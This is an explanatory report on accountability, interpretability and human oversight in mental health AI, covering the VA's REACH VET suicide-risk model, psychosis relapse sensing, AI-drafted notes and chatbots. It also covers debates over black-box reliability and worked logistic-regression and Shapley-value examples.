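# Accountability and Interpretability in Mental Health AI

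## What do accountability, interpretability and human oversight mean in mental health AI?

Mental health AI is any AI system whose outputs affect the assessment, treatment, monitoring, records or support of people in mental distress. The term covers both statistical models that rank hospital patients by suicide risk and chatbots that people confide in. Ethical guidance for such systems commonly calls for accountability, meaning that someone can answer for what a system does, and interpretability, meaning that people can understand why it did it. To secure both, the guidance usually relies on human oversight, which is a person's power and duty to check, override or stop a system. All of these terms have competing definitions, and what they require in practice depends a good deal on whether a clinician sees the output before the patient does.

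### Four kinds of system

Suicide-risk prediction already runs at national scale in the United States. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced REACH VET across its health facilities in 2017. Each month, staff run a model over patients' electronic health records to list the 0.1 percent of patients at each facility with the highest statistical risk. More than 130,000 veterans have appeared on these lists, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), a Military.com report. According to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, a coordinator has a week to open the list on an internal dashboard, find a suitable clinician for each patient and notify that clinician. The clinician then has a week to check the record for gaps in care, contact the veteran and write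 up the contact. The lists at the seven facilities GAO examined were short, with 16 to 46 names each in June 2021.

The model's result therefore passes through two people before the veteran learns of it in a phone call. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), VA's head of suicide prevention said that these calls are unscripted and that the caller mentions the elevated risk, offers resources and asks what would help. This kind of software is decision support, meaning it advises a clinician, who makes the decision.

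Passive monitoring uses sensors in a phone or watch to log movement, location, heart rate or sleep without the user entering anything. Software then uses the data to infer how the person is doing. In Britain, the CONNECT study is developing such a system to predict relapse in people with psychosis, which can involve hallucinations and delusions. *Evaluating Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis* (Bladon, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a cohort with a recruitment target of 1,100 people, who wear a commercial device, answer questions in an app and continue their usual care.

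*Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 58 people about a prediction algorithm that was still in development. The designers intend alerts to go to service users, to clinicians or to both, so whether a clinician reviews an alert before it reaches the service user remains a design choice. In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2025), some of the same interviewees feared that clinicians would judge their movements and routines, and they wanted to choose which data went to whom. The technique is also less mature than suicide-risk scoring. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, a 2026 review, cautions against treating it as a validated early-warning system for relapse.

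Large language models, programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of it, can write clinical notes. A psychiatrist might use one to draft the record of an appointment in which a patient said that she sometimes wishes she would not wake up, that she would never act on it, and that her real worry is her sister. The draft might read "suicidal ideation, denies plan". The psychiatrist can correct it before signing, but a clinician who opens the record two years later may not know that an AI drafted the note. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, class documentation assistants as mainly administrative tools, but note that psychiatric records influence later risk assessments, insurance decisions, legal proceedings and patients' understanding of themselves. They warn in particular of drafts that drop qualifiers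 or turn a patient's story into confident diagnostic shorthand.

When a person in distress uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT, they are the first to read its output, and they usually read it alone. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) draws on interview studies in which people began using chatbots for everyday purposes, such as programming help, and later turned to them in moments of acute need, often because no other support was available or affordable. One interviewee described ChatGPT's guidance as "pure science". A therapist would normally start by explaining what kind of help they offer, what stays confidential and where to take a complaint. Pendse and colleagues found that chatbot users mostly begin without any of this information.

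### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use responsibility, accountability and liability as synonyms, although they can apply to different parties. Responsibility means the duties an actor has and the part it played in what happened. Accountability means the arrangements that require an actor to explain, document and answer for its duties, with consequences if it fails. Liability means the legal consequences and remedies that may follow harm. Madeira and colleagues make the same distinctions and divide the duties among three parties. The developer designs, trains and validates the system. The deployer, typically a hospital or clinic, puts it into use and has to test it locally, train staff and monitor it. The clinician judges whether an output fits the individual patient.

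Suppose a hospital buys a suicide-risk tool whose developer trained it on records containing very few young adults. The tool rates a nineteen-year-old as low risk. A psychiatrist, relying on the score, sends him home, and he attempts suicide that night. Much of the responsibility lies with the developer, which chose the data. The hospital, however, has to account for the event to the family and the health inspectorate, and explain why nobody tried the tool on local patients first. The psychiatrist may still be liable if the court treats the software as just another instrument and asks only whether she should have relied on it. Madeira and colleagues think this rule places too much of the burden on clinicians when the system is opaque or the hospital requires them to use it.

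Calling a system "accountable" means little unless we specify who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence. In 2024, for example, journalists at The Fuller Project reported that the REACH VET suicide-risk model gave weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no comparable group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans.

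At a hearing in September 2025, VA officials, including Evan Carey, acting director of the department's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, answered to members of Congress for the choice of variables in its suicide-risk model. The standard for judging the model is less clear. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that Carey defended the updated model by its performance at finding the veterans at highest risk. Critics wanted to know whether VA was overlooking women, which a model can do even if itperforms well on Carey's measure.

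As a result, VA introduced a corrected second version that added the two missing factors and removed race and ethnicity. McCarthy, a VA researcher, dates its introduction to June 2025 in the slides *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. That was three months before the hearing, so the pressure that led to the change probably came from reporters and the organisation Disabled American Veterans. Congress later used VA's 2026 funding law to encourage predictive modelling.

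It was easy to identify who was accountable here because VA is both the developer and the deployer. Where a hospital licenses a commercial product, the two organisations can each say the other is responsible. Answering to Congress also differs from recourse, which lets an affected person contest an output or complain and receive an answer. A woman the old model passed over received no call and would not have known there was anything to contest.

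### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Authors in this field do not agree on their vocabulary. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023) found 25 papers on "explainable" AI in psychiatry, 15 of them original research. By their count, only four of the 15 defined explainability explicitly, and ten named a technique instead of giving a definition. Pendse and colleagues found similar inconsistency in the wider literature. Some writers equate interpretability with explainability, and others with transparency. One group treats explainability as the set of tools for achieving interpretability, while another treats it as the broader concept. Pendse and colleagues avoid "explainability" when they write about people in distress because, in their view, an explanation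 casts the person as the passive recipient of an authority's knowledge.

In this report, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system produced an output. An explanation is whatever someone gives a person to make an output understandable, such as a list of factors or a written reason. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, though an unfaithful explanation can still be plausible. Transparency is disclosure about the system as a whole, including that AI is in use and what its purpose, data, tests and limits are. Joyce and colleagues use "transparency" differently, for models whose inputs and internal features correspond to things that clinicians recognise. A model could be transparent in their sense even if the patients it scores don't know it exists.

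Some models are simple enough to read directly. The first REACH VET model was a penalised logistic regression with 61 predictors, which VA had cut down from 381. In an ordinary logistic regression every item in the record, x, has a fixed weight, β. The computer multiplies each item by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ))

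Each weight β converts to an odds ratio, e^β. If a recent emergency visit had a weight of 0.7 (an invented figure), a visit would roughly double the odds of the outcome, with everything else in the record unchanged. Anyone who has the table of weights can redo the sum for one patient and see which items raised or lowered it. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure discourages large weights, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors towards zero or exactly to zero.

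This kind of readability has limits. McCarthy notes that the deployed algorithm also handles interactions and non-linear effects, so one item's contribution can depend on another, as with "divorced and male". Few clinicians would work through 61 predictors between appointments. The weights also reflect associations in past data, so an item with a large weight is not necessarily a cause of the predicted outcome.

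Other models cannot be understood by reading them directly. Joyce and colleagues call a model a black box when the computation between input and output is too complex for anyone to see by inspection why it produced that output; deep neural networks are their standard example. Developers commonly run a second algorithm alongside such a model to generate explanations. REACH VET has moved toward this kind of model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a second version that uses 650 predictors and ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models. An ensemble usually has no single table of weights to consult, so explaining one veteran's score will probably require an additional method, and somebody will have to check that the explanation is faithful to the model.

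Explaining a single output is a different task from describing the whole system. An official at one VA facility told GAO that the model had picked out newly diagnosed cancer patients because of their heavy use of hospital care. That explanation helps the clinician making the call, who would open the conversation differently with a cancer patient than with someone who had recently attempted suicide. GAO also published the full list of 61 variables, which doesn't explain any individual's score but lets outsiders see that the model leaves out sexual trauma. Even a faithful explanation of one veteran's result would probably not have revealed that omission.

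The wearables in the CONNECT study are a second example. In Bladon and colleagues' pilot, the typical Fitbit wearer had valid heart-rate data on 80 percent of days and the typical Samsung wearer on 31 percent, and the team stopped using the Samsung watch. A clinician reading a relapse alert would want to know about such gaps in the data, but a list of the factors behind the alert might well omit them.

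### Three forms of oversight

"Human in the loop", the usual phrase for oversight, covers arrangements that give a person quite different powers. Under case-by-case approval, an output has no effect until someone accepts it, as when a psychiatrist reads, corrects and signs an AI-drafted note. REACH VET comes close, since a clinician reviews the record before contacting the veteran. However, VA guidance requires the clinician to tell a newly listed veteran about the elevated risk, so the clinician controls the care that follows but cannot veto the listing. When a name comes up again in later months, as it often does, the clinician has more discretion and may decide that no further outreach is necessary.

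Monitoring with power to intervene lets the system run while a person watches and can step in. It suits data that arrive too fast for anyone to approve item by item, such as a heart-rate feed. The people whom Eisner and colleagues interviewed wanted relapse alerts to be interpreted by a clinician or a dedicated digital team, someone who knew their circumstances. They feared that a false alarm could lead to hospital or heavier medication, and that a true one might bring no help. Their preference fits either a team that approves every alert before it goes out or one that monitors a dashboard while alerts go straight to patients. A monitoring team may not reach a frightened patient until after the alert has arrived.

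Reviewing afterwards means examining a series of past outputs and what people did with them. VA officials can use a dashboard to see whether staff completed each required step. McCarthy reports that staff attempted outreach to 43 percent of listed veterans in March 2017, 86 percent in December 2018 and 99 percent in September 2021, and that 89 percent of the attempts in September 2021 succeeded. These figures are good evidence that clinicians act on the list, but they are not evidence about whether the right people are on it. Checking that requires a different kind of review, with data on the veterans the model left out.

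No clinician approves a general-purpose chatbot's replies before the user sees them. Monitoring and later review are still possible, but the company that runs the service has to do them.

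## Why does mental health AI need to be accountable and interpretable?

Accountability and interpretability both appear in general guidance on AI in health. In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced its first global report on the subject, with six guiding principles that include "transparency, explainability and intelligibility" and "responsibility and accountability" (ITU, 2022). Piers Gooding and colleagues organise *Digital Futures in Mind*, their report on technology in mental health and disability services, around similar themes. Professional bodies tend to place the duty on the individual practitioner. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, holds psychologists fully responsible for everything they provide, including any output that software generates for them.

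Tavory (2024), in *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, groups such principles under the label "responsible AI" and gives the usual reasons for them. Patients need explanations to give informed consent, and people reviewing a system need them to find bias and correct mistakes. Accountability is meant partly to secure a remedy for anyone the system harms. In the chapter *Other Issues of Transparency and Explainability*, Gooding and colleagues add the more basic point that people cannot consent to, or opt out of, an automated decision they don't know about. They want services to tell people when a system has made a decision about them and to name a human contact who can check or correct it.

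These arguments also apply to software that reads heart scans, but the case for accountability and interpretability is stronger in psychiatry. Clinicians there have fewer ways to check an output, and a wrong one can cause a patient to lose credibility or freedom.

### What is different about psychiatry

A doctor who doubts a computer's reading of a chest X-ray can look at the X-ray, and some imaging software marks the area that most influenced its diagnosis. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, point out that if the software diagnoses a collapsed lung but marks the patient's shoulder, a radiologist will see the mistake at once. But if a suicide-risk tool lists "history of suicidality" as the main factor behind a patient's score, the psychiatrist has no comparable way to confirm that this history matters to how the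 patient is today. A mistake would also be hard to notice, because the factor would sound reasonable for almost anyone with such a history.

Psychiatry has few biological tests. Zheng and Zhang (2025) note in *Psychiatry in the age of AI* that the standard diagnostic manuals rely on symptoms, without objective biomarkers to support them. Patients with the same diagnosis may also have quite different problems. According to McCradden and colleagues, some scientists and clinicians believe two people can share a diagnosis without having any symptoms in common.

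Treatment results are also weak evidence of whether a model works well. Zheng and Zhang cite a large trial of the antidepressant citalopram in which only about 28 to 33 percent of patients reached remission on this first treatment. If a model recommends a drug and the drug fails, the psychiatrist learns little about the model, because first treatments usually don't bring remission.

This leaves the patient's own account as the main evidence in most cases. People can be wrong about their own minds, but *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* states that they have exclusive access to many of their desires and beliefs. It recommends that physicians accept what patients report about them unless there is good reason not to.

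Psychiatrists can also detain people and treat them against their will, which few other doctors can do. McCradden and colleagues worry that AI predictions could contribute to unnecessary stays in institutions and, in extreme cases, to decisions that take away a patient's right to choose their treatment. Madeira and colleagues add that an AI output can influence whether a clinician believes a patient.

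### When a score outranks the patient

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term testimonial injustice for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. McCradden and colleagues apply the idea to an imaginary patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with low mood, anxiety and very distressing suicidal thoughts, and asks for treatment. A triage model predicts that the patient is unlikely to need urgent care. The prediction reflects an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable moods and relationships, and gives little weight to the patient's reasons for thinking things are worse than usual. Staff refer the patient back to their outpatient team.

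The referral may have been correct. McCradden and colleagues accept that an emergency department is sometimes the wrong place for a patient like this. They object to how the staff decided, because nobody examined the patient while considering that the patient might be right and the score wrong. The patient may also start to doubt their own judgement after learning that a computer rated their crisis as minor.

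A high score can lead a clinician to override a patient in the same way. In another of their cases, a patient agrees to let an app scan their social media posts for signs of suicide risk. After a day of bad news, the patient shares an article with a joke about jumping off the balcony, and the app alerts their psychiatrist. The patient says they are not suicidal, but the psychiatrist feels obliged to act on the alert and starts an application for a compulsory hospital evaluation.

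Neither case is clearly an injustice in Fricker's sense. A clinician who gives weight to a well-tested statistic is not necessarily prejudiced, even if the statistic contradicts the patient. Patients also have reasons to hide things. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* describes people with experience of psychiatric services who hold back psychotic symptoms because they fear detention and forced medication. Much of a risk score's appeal is that it might pick up something a frightened patient has left out.

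The charge of injustice is therefore strongest where prejudice is involved. One source of prejudice is the patient's diagnosis. McCradden and colleagues cite stereotypes of people with mental illness as unreliable or emotionally unstable, which lead clinicians to discount what these patients report. *Psychiatrization, assertions of epistemic justice, and the question of agency* goes further and locates the problem in psychiatric diagnosis itself, so more sympathetic listening by individual clinicians would not be enough to solve it.

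Bias can also enter a model through medical records. *Scaling injustice*, which concerns dissociative identity disorder, describes records in which clinicians doubt patients' symptoms, disbelieve their reports of trauma and write of "inconsistent histories". A model that learns from these records will reproduce the disbelief. The same bias may have affected the emergency patient, if the triage model learned from notes by clinicians who took people with the patient's diagnosis less seriously.

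Madeira and colleagues call the result "machine-credentialed disbelief". In their view, AI does not create testimonial injustice, since clinicians already have the power to disbelieve patients, but it gives the disbelief the authority of a number and repeats it throughout a service. A patient who wants to dispute the number starts from a weak position. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* argues that when patients reject what software has inferred about them from their phone data, clinicians are likely to give the patients too little credibility and the data too much.

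Interpretability and accountability would both have helped the patient in the emergency department. If the staff could have seen that the low score came mainly from an old diagnosis, they would have had a reason to disregard the score, and expecting to answer for the referral would have given them a motive to check where the score came from. McCradden and colleagues describe a better response, in which the clinician takes the patient's distress as real and either admits the patient, if resources allow, or keeps the outpatient referral and adds follow-up calls, a change of medication or an earlier appointment.

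### The argument from reasons

The emergency case suggests a more general argument, which joins the two requirements:

1. Whoever makes a serious decision about a person owes that person reasons for it.
2. Nobody can give reasons for an output they do not understand.
3. So whoever relies on AI outputs in serious decisions has to understand those outputs, and accountability needs interpretability.

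In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) makes a similar connection through human agency. People need adequate knowledge of their options to make their own decisions. A clinician who knows how a tool arrived at its output can weigh that output against everything else she knows about the patient, but if the tool is a black box, she can only choose whether to rely on it.

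The first premise is hard to deny in psychiatry, at least for decisions such as detention. The step from the first premise to the second is weaker, because a psychiatrist owes her patient reasons for her decision, whereas the second premise concerns the software's output. She might tell a patient, "I want you to stay because you told me you have a plan and nobody will be at home with you tonight." That is a complete reason, and it doesn't mention the risk score. Or she might say, "This tool identified people at risk reliably when researchers tested it, and it has identified you." This gives a reason for relying on the output, though she may have no idea how the software produced it.

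### Is a reliable black box good enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that evidence of a system's accuracy can be reason enough to rely on it, and that careful testing should take priority over explaining how the system works. Doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and medical theories about why treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. In psychiatry, for example, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials support it, although researchers are still unsure how it works.

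McCradden and colleagues use the same comparison, although they are much more worried about AI in psychiatry. Clinicians don't know precisely how psychoactive drugs produce their effects, but evidence from prospective trials in relevant patients justifies prescribing them. Similarly, a clinician could obtain informed consent by telling patients how researchers evaluated the AI system and how she is using its prediction. McCradden and colleagues even see a danger in relying on explanations of the model to obtain consent, because a clinician who talks about how the software works may neglect to justify her own judgement, and patients will be less able to argue with her.

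Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related view, computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). On this view, people are justified in trusting the results of a process if it reliably gives correct results, even if no one can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests or a record of successful use. They hold that a trustworthy result is necessary but not sufficient to justify an action, so the doctor still has to deliberate about what to do with it.

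If London, Durán and Jongsma are right, the argument from reasons doesn't show that accountability requires interpretability. Accountable clinicians need good reasons for relying on a system, but validation can supply those reasons even when the system isn't interpretable.

Much then depends on what the validation tested. Hildt discusses software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher, without explanation, when a call sounded like a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. In a later randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who had the software's help did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without it. The dispatchers who received alerts seem to have largely ignored them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have contributed, along with poor training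 and the number of false alarms, but nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons.

The software's accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to what would happen when people used it. The comparison with drugs such as lithium justifies using an opaque tool only if there is evidence about the decisions people make with it and what happens to their patients. In 2022, McCradden and colleagues reviewed the field and found only limited evidence that AI improved clinical outcomes.

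### Detention and disputed diagnoses

Even a well-validated tool can be justified for one use and not another. In an invented example, a service sees 10,000 patients, of whom 100 will attempt suicide in the next three months. A tool flags 80 of those 100, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 patients, or 495 people. About 14 percent of the 575 people flagged will attempt suicide.

Offering a phone call to everyone on the list is easy to defend, because eighty people get help when they need it and the others lose a few minutes. If the service instead detained everyone on the list, it would lock up about six people who would not have attempted suicide for every one who would have. The same validation evidence that supports phoning people cannot by itself justify detaining any particular person.

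This reply to London is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits Durán and Jongsma's own view that reliability is not sufficient for action. Madeira and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about suicide prediction, and hold that services should not treat risk scores as justification for restricting someone's freedom.

Someone facing detention also needs to know the reasons for their score in order to challenge it. If a psychiatrist tells a man that his score is high partly because he missed three appointments, he can answer that he was in hospital with a broken leg.

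The reply shows that a detained person is owed reasons specific to them, but those reasons need not come from the software. A psychiatrist who treats a high score as a prompt to interview the patient, and then finds independent grounds for detention, can explain her decision even if she doesn't know how the software produced the score. The case for interpretability grows stronger as the decision depends more on the software's output. Madeira and colleagues want psychiatric systems to provide intelligible reasoning, limits of confidence and warnings when a patient differs from the people in the system's data, but they don't insist on full technical transparency.

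A model's accuracy is hard to measure in psychiatry because researchers have to compare its outputs with the right answers, and people often disagree about what those are. Researchers usually rely instead on what past clinicians wrote in the record. Madeira and colleagues warn that diagnostic labels, patterns of service use and histories of coercion may reflect social inequalities rather than stable clinical facts. For example, McCradden and colleagues note that some groups face barriers to care and reach services only when they are severely ill, so the records make illness in these groups look more severe than it is.

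Suppose clinicians in one city have for years detained young Black men more readily than other patients with the same symptoms. A model that predicts detention there will score well on accuracy by reproducing this bias. Researchers cannot detect the bias from the accuracy score because they measure accuracy against the clinicians' biased decisions.

Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by using software to find new categories of illness in brain scans, genetic data and other measurements. Zheng and Zhang are optimistic about the approach, but they report that the resulting subtypes may not reappear in other groups of patients and that their clinical meaning remains unclear.

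The strength of this reply depends on what a model predicts. Whether someone attempted suicide is much less open to dispute than whether they have a personality disorder, although officials miss or misclassify some attempts and deaths. Disputed labels are therefore a less serious problem for a model like REACH VET than for software that assigns diagnoses. Interpretability is also only a partial remedy. A list of factors might show that a model relies heavily on previous detentions and give a hospital reason to investigate, but correcting the records is a separate and much larger job.

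### Do clinicians meet the same standard?

The reasons clinicians give are not always reliable, so it can seem unfair to ask more of a machine. Madeira and colleagues cite a national survey of 254 psychiatrists in Italy, most of whom reported defensive practice, meaning that fear of complaints or lawsuits had influenced their clinical behaviour. A psychiatrist who admits a patient partly to protect herself will probably write in the notes only that the patient was at risk. This is the kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation that critics fear from software. McCradden and colleagues also acknowledge that race and ethnicity can bias psychiatric diagnoses, and that AI may help reduce these inconsistencies.

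This is a good objection to rejecting an opaque tool in favor of a clinician who is less accurate and no easier to understand. It is a weaker argument for no longer asking for explanations. If psychiatrists often give poor reasons for detaining people, one sensible response is to examine their reasons more carefully too.

A psychiatrist also differs from a model in two relevant ways. First, a patient's lawyer can question a psychiatrist, who may change her mind while answering, and a regulator can discipline her if her reasons were bad. None of this is possible with a risk score, so a person has to be able to answer for it, and that person needs to know something about how the model produced it. Second, a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it scores, whereas one psychiatrist's prejudice affects only her own patients. Women veterans were affected in this way by the first version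 of REACH VET. *Scaling injustice* makes a similar point about biased records, and adds that bias becomes harder to contest once it is inside a model.

Software that explains its outputs could even worsen the problem of unfaithful human reasons. McCradden and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians tended to regard explanations as a way to justify their own decisions. A psychiatrist who has already decided to discharge someone might copy the software's listed factors into the notes, whether or not they influenced her decision. Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions has to be tested experimentally.

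### What the two principles leave out

Tavory accepts the principles of responsible AI but thinks they neglect human relationships. She begins with a WhatsApp message that a mental health support bot sent to a user it addressed as Rachel. In a warm and apologetic tone, the bot told her that its free version would end on 18 May and that support would continue only in the paid one. The company had made clear that the bot was not a therapist, and the message explained the change clearly. On most readings of the principles, the company had done nothing wrong. But a human therapist could not properly end a relationship with a vulnerable client this way.

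To deal with such cases, Tavory turns to the ethics of care, a tradition from feminist theory that began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan. It starts from the fact that people depend on one another and focuses on what we owe to those who depend on us, whereas theories of rights tend to start from independent individuals who make their own choices.

Tavory turns the political theorist Joan Tronto's five elements of care into duties for developers. Developers would have to find out what users need and recognise which needs their product cannot meet. They would take responsibility for the product for as long as people use it, and check that it works as planned, with human support where necessary. They would also monitor how users respond and involve patients in the design. For Rachel's bot, this would have meant planning the end of the free service around the users' state of mind. Tavory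 also wants companies to keep users' disclosures confidential to a standard closer to a therapist's, instead of relying on consent to a long privacy policy.

She intends these duties to add to responsible AI, not replace it. Her criticism is best understood as being about what accountability should cover. A company can only answer for duties it has, so if it has no duty of care towards its users, even perfect accountability will not help someone like Rachel. Enforcement is the weaker part of the proposal. Tavory suggests that ethics committees like those in hospitals could examine each product, but she concedes that critics may object to an optional, case-by-case process. A company that would make money by closing its free version has an obvious reason not to convene such a committee.

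In *Themes for Responsible Public Governance*, Gooding and colleagues raise a more political worry. They use accountability and transparency as headings but warn that doing so has dangers. Statements of principle are often unenforceable. Worse, a debate about how to audit a system can distract from the question of whether anyone should build it, and from the money and power behind it.

In 2014 the British charity Samaritans introduced an app that let people monitor someone else's social media account for signs of distress. The app was meant to get help to people in crisis, but it processed sensitive information about people's emotional state, and critics pointed out that malicious users could use it to find and torment someone at a vulnerable moment. The charity abandoned the app after public protest. A clear explanation of why it had flagged a particular message would not have answered either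 objection.

Another case concerns Practice Fusion, an American company whose software advised doctors on prescribing. Purdue Pharma, a drug manufacturer, paid the company to create an alert that encouraged doctors to prescribe extended-release opioids. Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert, which ignored clinical guidelines. It appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019 and led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

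If a doctor had asked why the alert appeared for a particular patient, the software could have accurately listed the items in the patient's record that triggered it, but the doctor would still not have known that a drug company had paid for the alert. The scheme was discovered because the US government was investigating the company over a separate matter.

The Practice Fusion case supports Gooding and colleagues' warning about narrow safeguards, but it is also an argument for stronger accountability. An outside body with legal powers investigated the company's finances and made it answer for its actions. Gooding and colleagues would probably agree, since they argue that principles are useful only as part of a wider system that includes legislation, regulation, journalism and activism.

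### A framework for psychiatric AI

In *Ethical decision-making for AI in mental health*, Putica, Khanna and colleagues (2025) try to turn principles into a procedure that a psychiatric service could follow. They reviewed 83 studies and drew out six values: privacy, transparency and explainability, justice, beneficence, autonomy, and scientific integrity. Privacy came up most often, followed by transparency. Accountability is not a separate value on the list, although they mention it in connection with the theory behind transparency.

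Their framework has five stages: identification, analysis, decision-making, implementation, and review. A hospital that wanted to introduce a suicide-risk model would begin by listing everyone the model could affect, including patients, families and emergency staff, and how it could harm them. The hospital would then test the model's accuracy for different groups and check that its use was legal.

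At the third stage, clinicians, ethicists and people with lived experience of mental illness would agree on what level of risk should prompt a clinician's review, and how to distinguish passing thoughts of suicide from an immediate crisis. The hospital might also decide that only clinicians should see the scores. It would then train staff and put the model into use. Finally, it would review the results and fix what had gone wrong. Putica and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that detects warning signs with 85 percent accuracy, but staff take much longer to respond to its alerts overnight. The hospital would then need to change how the service works at night, which an explanation of the algorithm would not have revealed.

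The framework does not rank the six values. Putica and colleagues believe conflicts between them are unavoidable, for instance when a suicide-risk prediction calls for early intervention and the patient rejects the prediction. They want the people involved to identify each conflict, discuss the trade-off and keep watching its effects. This is realistic, but two hospitals could follow every step and still treat the same patient differently. What happens to the emergency patient in McCradden and colleagues' example would also depend on who took part in the discussion and how much weight they gave to patients' own accounts.

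Nobody has yet tested the framework in a working psychiatric service. Putica and colleagues acknowledge this and propose pilot studies with clinicians and patients. They also point out that institutions have widely adopted similar frameworks on theoretical grounds alone. That adoption is little evidence of whether any of them protects patients.

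## Can a mental health AI system's output be explained truthfully?

Whether anyone can truthfully explain an AI system's output depends largely on how the system works. In some risk models, the calculation itself is the explanation. More complex models need a second method to estimate which inputs mattered. A language model can write a reason for its answer, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

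### A risk score that a clinician can read

Suppose a clinic uses an invented model to estimate the probability that a patient will attempt suicide in the next three months. The model has three yes-or-no items, each of which counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't:

log-odds = −5 + 1.2 (past attempt) + 0.8 (recent discharge) + 0.5 (insomnia)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a patient with all three factors, the sum is −5 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −2.5. The logistic formula turns this into a probability:

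p = 1 / (1 + e^2.5) ≈ 0.076

The patient's estimated risk is therefore about 7.6 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for someone with none of the factors.

A clinician can see from this model how much each factor affects the estimate. A past attempt counts most, multiplying the odds by about 3.3, while a recent discharge multiplies them by 2.2 and insomnia by 1.6. If the record still lists insomnia but the patient has been sleeping well for a month, she can correct the score by subtracting the 0.5 for insomnia, which lowers the estimate to 4.7 percent. She can also see that nothing the patient tells her today about a plan or a reason for living affects the result.

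The weights are easy to misread as percentage points. Insomnia always adds 0.5 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 2.8 percentage points for a patient who has the other two factors and by 0.4 for a patient who has neither. Joyce and colleagues suggest giving clinicians natural frequencies, such as "about 8 in 100 patients like this one", because these may suit clinicians' reasoning better than probabilities do.

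A weight also does not measure cause. If the clinician prescribes sleeping tablets and the insomnia goes away, the score will fall, but the patient may be in as much danger as before. Her insomnia may have been a symptom of depression, which the tablets do not treat. Similarly, recently discharged patients may be at high risk partly because hospitals admit people who are already in danger. The weights also depend on what else is in the model. If the clinic added an item for severe depression, the weight for insomnia would probably shrink, because insomnia would no longer stand in for depression.

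The designers of REACH VET had the same limited aim. According to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021), they "identified individuals at risk rather than individual risk factors".

### Dividing a prediction among its causes: Shapley values

A complex model has no short table of weights, so developers often use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction. These shares describe the model's calculation, not the causes of the patient's condition, although people talk about them as causes.

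One common form of attribution uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share a team's winnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP.

The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the prediction changes when each factor joins. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. For factor i among n factors, the formula is:

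φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of factors that does not contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of factors in the group, and v(S) is the prediction from those factors alone. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which the members of S come before i and all other factors come after it.

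Take an invented model with two factors, where A is losing a job and B is heavy drinking. It puts the risk at 1 percent with neither factor, 3 percent with A, 2 percent with B and 8 percent with both. For a patient with both:

- If A joins first, the risk goes from 1 to 3 percent, a rise of 2 points. If A joins second, it goes from 2 to 8 percent, a rise of 6. The average is 4.
- If B joins first, the risk goes from 1 to 2 percent, a rise of 1 point. If B joins second, it goes from 3 to 8 percent, a rise of 5. The average is 3.

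The values add up to 7 points, the difference between 1 and 8 percent. The clinician would see "job loss, 4 points; heavy drinking, 3 points".

This explanation is correct by the rules of the method, but it hides how the two factors interact. On their own, they add 2 points and 1 point, which would bring the patient to 4 percent. The remaining 4 points arise only because the patient has both factors, and the Shapley method gives half of them to each. A model with no interaction at all could produce the same explanation:

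| Patient has | Risk in the first model | Risk in a model without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1% | 1% |
| Job loss only | 3% | 5% |
| Heavy drinking only | 2% | 4% |
| Both | 8% | 8% |

In both models, the patient's Shapley values are 4 and 3. But if the patient stopped drinking, the first model's estimate would fall to 3 percent and the second's only to 5 percent. A clinician deciding what to work on first would want to know which model she had. Some software reports the interaction between each pair of factors separately, but a model with 61 factors has 1,830 pairs.
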